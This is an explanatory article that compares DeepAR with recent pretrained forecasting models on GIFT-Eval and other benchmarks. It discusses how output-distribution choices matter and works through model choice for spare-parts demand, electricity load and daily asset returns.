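GIFT-Eval has become the standard benchmark for pretrained forecasting models. Its 97 tasks combine 23 datasets with different sampling frequencies and horizons. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models on these tasks, counting different sizes of the same model separately, and tuned the settings of each deep learning model. It divided each model's CRPS by that of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season, so a model that scores below 1 beats it. DeepAR probably used a Student's t output, the default in GluonTS, so its results are not evidence against Gaussian outputs.

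| Domain | Tasks | DeepAR | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 4 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Transport | 15 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Web and cloud computing | 20 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Nature | 15 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Healthcare | 5 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Energy | 32 | 1.37 | 0.63 |
| Economics and finance | 6 | 1.41 | 0.73 |
| All | 97 | 0.97 | 0.56 |

A few very bad results account for much of DeepAR's poor average. Its average rank of 11.8 was better than the 13.2 of automatically tuned ARIMA, but its average score of 0.97 was worse than ARIMA's 0.81. In the economics and finance tasks, for example, which use the M4 data, DeepAR scored 0.82 on the yearly series, where it ranked fourth, and 0.84 on the quarterly series, but its average on the other four tasks works out to about 1.7. A forecaster who compares DeepAR with a naive forecast on held-out data would notice such a failure before using the model.

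Later evaluations average the ratios geometrically, which gives a single failure less weight. By this measure, *Chronos-2* (2026), a paper on one of Amazon's pretrained models, reports that quantile loss on GIFT-Eval was 15% lower for DeepAR than for the seasonal naive forecast, and 50% lower for TiRex, another pretrained model. DeepAR's point forecasts were 34% worse than the naive ones, while TiRex's were 28% better. Both models compare better with the naive method on quantile loss than on point accuracy, probably because the naive method's forecast distribution is crude and easy to beat.

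DeepAR does better on a second collection of datasets, Chronos Benchmark II, where its quantile loss was 30% lower than the naive forecast's (95% confidence interval: 10% to 45%). *Chronos-2* (2025), which introduced the model of that name, reports reductions of 47% for Chronos-2 and 39% to 42% for four other pretrained models. DeepAR's loss was therefore about 31% higher than Chronos-2's.

The leading models change within months. *t0* (2026), a September paper on another pretrained model, reports that the model's newer version has a CRPS of 0.474 relative to the naive forecast. Only TimesFM 3.0 and Granite-PatchTST-FM did better. DeepAR's relative CRPS is about 0.85.

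Some pretrained models were trained on parts of the benchmark. For example, Chronos-2's training data overlap with the training portions of some GIFT-Eval datasets, but not the test portions. This overlap can't explain the whole lead, because *Toto 2.0* describes models that were pretrained without public forecasting data and still ranked first among pretrained models on GIFT-Eval in June 2026.

A more serious limitation for a retailer is that few GIFT-Eval series include covariates, and the *t0* evaluation used none. GIFT-Eval also has only four sales tasks, so it hardly tests the retail forecasting that Amazon designed DeepAR for.

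### Smaller comparisons

Besher and colleagues ran DeepAR and other models with default settings on three datasets. They used the Darts version of DeepAR, so the output was probably Gaussian, as in the Darts tutorial. The table shows the CRPS.

| Dataset | DeepAR | Chronos-2 | TimesFM 2.5 | Best model | DeepAR's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly airline passengers | 39.7 | 28.9 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 8th of 13 |
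| Hourly road traffic | 0.0157 | 0.0109 | 0.0098 | 0.0077 | 9th of 13 |
| Daily COVID-19 cases in Belgium | 48.3 | 44.3 | 50.3 | 42.2 | 3rd of 16 |

The airline result is weak evidence of how well DeepAR performs when used properly, because the model was trained on a single series of 132 months, less than half of the 300 observations that AWS requires.

An LSTM that outputs quantiles was the best model on the traffic data, with half of DeepAR's CRPS. Its mean absolute error was also about half of DeepAR's, 0.0108 against 0.0209, so most of the difference comes from the centre of the forecasts rather than the shape of the distribution. Changing DeepAR's output head would probably not have closed the gap unless it also helped the network learn a more accurate centre.

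On the COVID-19 data, DeepAR came third in CRPS and second in the interval score, but its 95% intervals contained only 82% of outcomes. Besher and colleagues trained each model once and tested it from a single forecast date, and they describe the results as illustrative.

For the 963 traffic sensors, they also found that DeepAR took 121 seconds to train and 0.2 seconds to forecast, while Chronos-2 needed no training but took 661 seconds to forecast on the same graphics processor. A pretrained model saves time when a user needs one forecast, but a small trained network can take much less computing time when a user updates thousands of forecasts every hour.

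*Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* tested DeepAR more fairly, using a Student's t output and trying 40 combinations of settings, including the number of layers, context length and lags. The data were recordings from the cortex of five mice, sampled 35 times per second, and the models forecast 18, 35 and 70 steps ahead. PatchTST, TiDE and a fine-tuned version of Chronos were consistently more accurate than the classical models, but DeepAR was not.

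PatchTST and TiDE also used Student's t outputs, so the choice of distribution can't explain why they did better than DeepAR. Both forecast all future steps at once, which may have helped. DeepAR also had few related series to learn from, because each mouse supplied only four, one for each brain region.

The pretrained models Chronos and Moirai did poorly on these recordings without further training. Most of Chronos's training series have intervals of an hour or longer, so they have little in common with brain recordings. After training on the recordings, Chronos became competitive. Both models have since had new versions, but a user with unusual data should still test a pretrained model before relying on its benchmark rank.

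*A Worrying Analysis of Probabilistic Time-series Models for Sales Forecasting* (Jung, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) compared DeepAR with simpler models on daily sales of 6,032 online shops, using ten test periods and 72 combinations of settings. A plain feedforward network had a root mean squared error of 72.2, against 76.7 for DeepAR. DeepAR had the best quantile loss, but the feedforward network produced no distribution and so couldn't be compared on that measure.

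Jung and colleagues also found almost no difference between Gaussian and negative binomial outputs, with quantile losses of 0.140 and 0.138. Leaving out the scaling raised the loss to 0.162. They had kept only shops with sales every day since January 2019, and a Gaussian fits such series far better than those of slow-selling products.

### How pretrained models forecast a new series

A DeepAR user trains a network on related series before forecasting. With a pretrained model, the developers have already done the training on a very large collection of other series. In zero-shot forecasting, the user supplies the recent history of a series, and the pretrained model forecasts its future values without changing its weights.

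The model can do this because many series share patterns such as daily cycles, trends and sudden jumps. If a new umbrella shop supplies 200 days of sales that are higher every Saturday, the model can detect the weekly cycle and extend it, even though it wasn't trained on this shop's data. It can't predict the effect of the shop's promotions unless the history shows that effect and the model accepts covariates, as Chronos-2 does.

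Most of these models are transformers. They usually rescale the history, cut it into short patches and compare the patches with one another. Toto 2.0, for example, uses patches of 32 time steps. It marks the future patches as missing and fills them all in in a single pass.

The larger Toto 2.0 models were trained on 5 trillion data points, of which 57.5% were synthetic and the rest were measurements from the developers' own computer systems. A user can also fine-tune a pretrained model by continuing its training on their own data. This requires some of the work that zero-shot forecasting avoids, but it can correct a poor match like the one in the mouse recordings.

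### Why the output heads changed

The early pretrained models differed in their output heads. Lag-Llama resembles DeepAR most closely because it takes lagged values as input, outputs a Student's t distribution and samples one step at a time. Several developers have since switched to predicting quantiles.

| Model family | Original output | Later output |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai | mixture of normal, log-normal, Student's t and negative binomial | quantiles (Moirai 2.0) |
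| Toto | mixture of Student's t distributions | nine quantiles (Toto 2.0) |
| Chronos | bins | quantiles (Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2) |

TimesFM 2.5 and TiRex also output quantiles. Both have newer versions, TimesFM 3.0 and TiRex-2. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), TimesFM 3.0 had a lower scaled absolute error than TimesFM 2.5 in all 16 comparisons at short and medium horizons.

Besides the instability of their mixture, Toto's developers cite the stability and calibration of quantile heads, which they describe as standard among leading models.

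Benchmarks also give an incentive to use quantile heads. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) explains that GIFT-Eval approximates the CRPS by averaging quantile losses over a fixed set of levels. A model with a quantile head trains on almost the same quantity, unlike a model trained on likelihood. Such scores usually use levels from 0.1 to 0.9, as in the neural activity benchmark, so an accurate 0.99 quantile doesn't improve a model's score.

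Some developers have kept output heads that don't predict fixed quantiles. *CENTILE* (2026), which describes a model for computer-system measurements, argues for a mixture of Student's t distributions because a quantile head's levels are fixed during training. Predicting a different level later requires refitting the head, whereas a mixture can supply any quantile. *Baguan-TS* (2026) describes a model that divides the range from $-10$ to 10 standard deviations around the recent average into 5,000 bins. Each bin is 0.004 standard deviations wide, so rounding values to a bin has little effect.

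### Whether the head explains the progress

Toto 2.0's improvement over the previous version doesn't show how much a quantile head contributes, because Toto 2.0 also has a new optimiser, smaller patches, different training data and a different method for forecasting several steps. *Moirai 2.0* (2025) reports fifth and sixth places among the pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, well ahead of its larger predecessor, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the quantile head either.

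A few experiments change only the model's output distribution. *DELPHYNE* (2025) compared three options on stock returns, using the same transformer and training for each. A single distribution had a worse negative log-likelihood than either a mixture of Student's t distributions or Moirai's original mixture, and the two mixtures performed similarly. Log-likelihood is sensitive to the shape of the predicted distribution, so this is good evidence that one standard distribution was too restrictive for those returns.

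*Beyond Accuracy* found similarly low calibration errors for different heads, including mixtures of five Gaussians or five Student's t distributions, but not for a single Gaussian. These results support moving away from a single Gaussian in pretrained models, but they give no reason to prefer quantiles to a Student's t or a mixture.

The choice still affects what a user can do with the forecast, because separate quantiles for each week don't give the distribution of the total over several weeks. Toto 2.0 can forecast long horizons in blocks, but it feeds back the median of each block, so this doesn't produce random sample paths either. A model that leads the benchmarks may therefore be unable to forecast the distribution of that total, which DeepAR can do.

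### A procedure for choosing

Besher and colleagues' guide to choosing a method starts with the output the decision requires. Starting with the data type is quicker because it immediately rules out some distributions.

1. Check which values can occur. Frequent zeros, small counts and fixed limits rule out a Gaussian or a Student's t. For large totals far from zero, both remain possible.
2. Write down the number that the decision needs, such as the 0.9 quantile for each hour or the 0.99 quantile of a two-week total. Score the candidates on that number.
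3. Count the related series and the length of their histories. With hundreds of related series, DeepAR is worth training. With one or a few, start with a classical or pretrained model.
4. Decide whether the forecast must include whole paths or extreme quantiles. If so, a model that outputs only the quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 is not enough by itself.

Whichever model is chosen first should be tested against a simple baseline and over several forecast dates. GIFT-Eval shows that even a tuned DeepAR can do worse than repeating last season's values.

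### Slow-moving spare parts

A distributor stocks 2,000 spare parts, most of which sell only occasionally. New stock takes two weeks to arrive, and the distributor wants to run out of a part in at most 1% of these two-week periods, so it needs the 0.99 quantile of each part's total demand over two weeks. The data are many related series of small counts with many zeros.

The first model to try is DeepAR with a negative binomial output. It can forecast counts, learn from all the parts together, and give two-week totals by summing demand along each sample path. The distributor should draw at least 1,000 paths per part, because 100 are too few to estimate the 0.99 quantile.

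To test the model, the distributor forecasts two separate two-week periods for each part and counts how many of the 4,000 totals exceed the stock level. The expected count is usually below 40 because demand comes in whole units, so the lowest stock level that meets the 1% target often has a predicted risk below 1%. The correct comparison is the sum of the predicted risks. If that sum is 28 but 45 totals exceed the stock level, the difference is about three standard errors and the model fails the test. The standard error calculation assumes independent errors, so the distributor should check that one event didn't cause most of the shortages.

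The next step depends on where the model fails. If the shortages are mainly in parts that sell in batches, a hurdle distribution is the natural replacement. If the forecasts for most parts underestimate how often large orders occur, the Tweedie distribution is a better candidate. If the one-day forecasts pass and only the totals fail, the errors are probably correlated over time, and changing the output distribution won't help.

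Published point-forecast scores are a poor guide to choosing between these models. *Self-Evolving Time-Series Forecasting Agents with Episodic Memory and Online Policy Learning* (2026) lists similar scores for five pretrained models on monthly demand for car parts, with scaled absolute errors between 0.69 and 0.73 times the seasonal naive forecast's. Absolute error is also lowest on average when the forecast is the median, which is zero for a part that sells in fewer than half of all months, so a forecast of zero can score well and still be useless for setting stock levels.

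### Hourly electricity load

A utility forecasts the load of 20 districts for the next 24 hours and buys enough power to cover the 0.9 quantile of each hour's load. Each district's load is the sum of thousands of customers' use and stays far above zero. There are only 20 series, and the utility decides how much to buy for each hour separately.

The first model to try is a pretrained one that accepts a temperature forecast, such as Chronos-2. *It's TIME* (2026), a benchmark of recent datasets that the models are unlikely to have seen in training, includes two electricity datasets. The table shows the normalised CRPS of five models (lower is better).

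| Dataset | Chronos-2 | TiRex | Toto 1.0 | TimesFM 2.5 | Moirai 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWELD Load | 0.316 | 0.312 | 0.319 | 0.335 | 0.342 |
| OpenElectricity NEM | 0.463 | 0.538 | 0.480 | 0.507 | 0.532 |

Chronos-2 was best on one dataset and almost tied for best on the other. These scores are for older versions of Toto and TimesFM, so the utility should include the new ones if it can.

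The model has to beat two simple alternatives on the 0.9 quantile loss: the load at the same hour last week, and a regression on temperature and the calendar, each with a spread estimated from past errors. It must also be calibrated on hot days, which matter most. If the test period contains 60 hot days, the load at 18:00 should stay below the predicted 0.9 quantile on about 54 of them, with a standard error of 2.3 if the days are independent. If it stays below on only 46, the predicted quantile is too low on hot days, even if the model's average score is good.

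A conformal correction based on earlier hot days is the simplest remedy. If the errors vary with temperature in a way that a fixed margin can't correct, the utility can fine-tune the model on its own past data.

The choice changes if the utility wants to plan how to use a battery. The battery's charge depends on the sequence of loads over the day, so the planner needs forecasts of whole load paths. One option is to take the errors from a randomly chosen past day, all 24 hours together, and add them to the median forecast. Another is to use DeepAR with a Gaussian output, which is a reasonable distribution for such large totals. Because the utility has only 20 series and DeepAR has weak results on GIFT-Eval's energy tasks, the utility should test both.

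### Daily asset returns

A fund holds 30 stocks and needs to know the daily loss that it should exceed on only one day in 100. Returns vary around a mean near zero, their variance changes over time, and large losses are more common than a Gaussian implies. Because the decision concerns only the value of the whole fund, the fund can calculate what its present holdings would have returned on each past day and forecast that single series instead of modelling 30 correlated ones.

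With one series, the first model to try is GARCH with Student's t errors. It has few parameters and models the changing variance and heavy tails. DeepAR's good results in FinStressTS came from simulated returns, so they are not enough reason to prefer it here. GIFT-Eval's economics and finance tasks don't justify choosing it either, because their M4 series are mostly not returns.

Over 1,000 held-out days, the loss should exceed the forecast on about 10 days, with a standard error of 3.1. If it exceeds the forecast on 20, the fund should reject the model. If seven of 10 large losses fall within the same month, the predicted variance reacts too slowly to turbulence, even though the total is right.

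If the losses are too frequent but spread evenly over time, the fund can keep the GARCH variance and replace the Student's t distribution with the distribution of past standardised errors, adding a Pareto tail for losses beyond the largest of those errors. If the losses cluster, the fund should change the variance model first.

A neural network is more attractive when an investor has long histories for hundreds of assets, and a mixture is then a better output to try first than a single Gaussian. *Heads, Not Backbones* compared outputs on five financial datasets, and the Gaussian was never the best. Gaussian mixtures did best on monthly and daily returns of the S&P 500 and on the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility. On interest rates and exchange rates, however, a point forecast with a constant spread was competitive or best. Any network should have to beat that simple forecast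 before the investor uses the network to set a risk limit.
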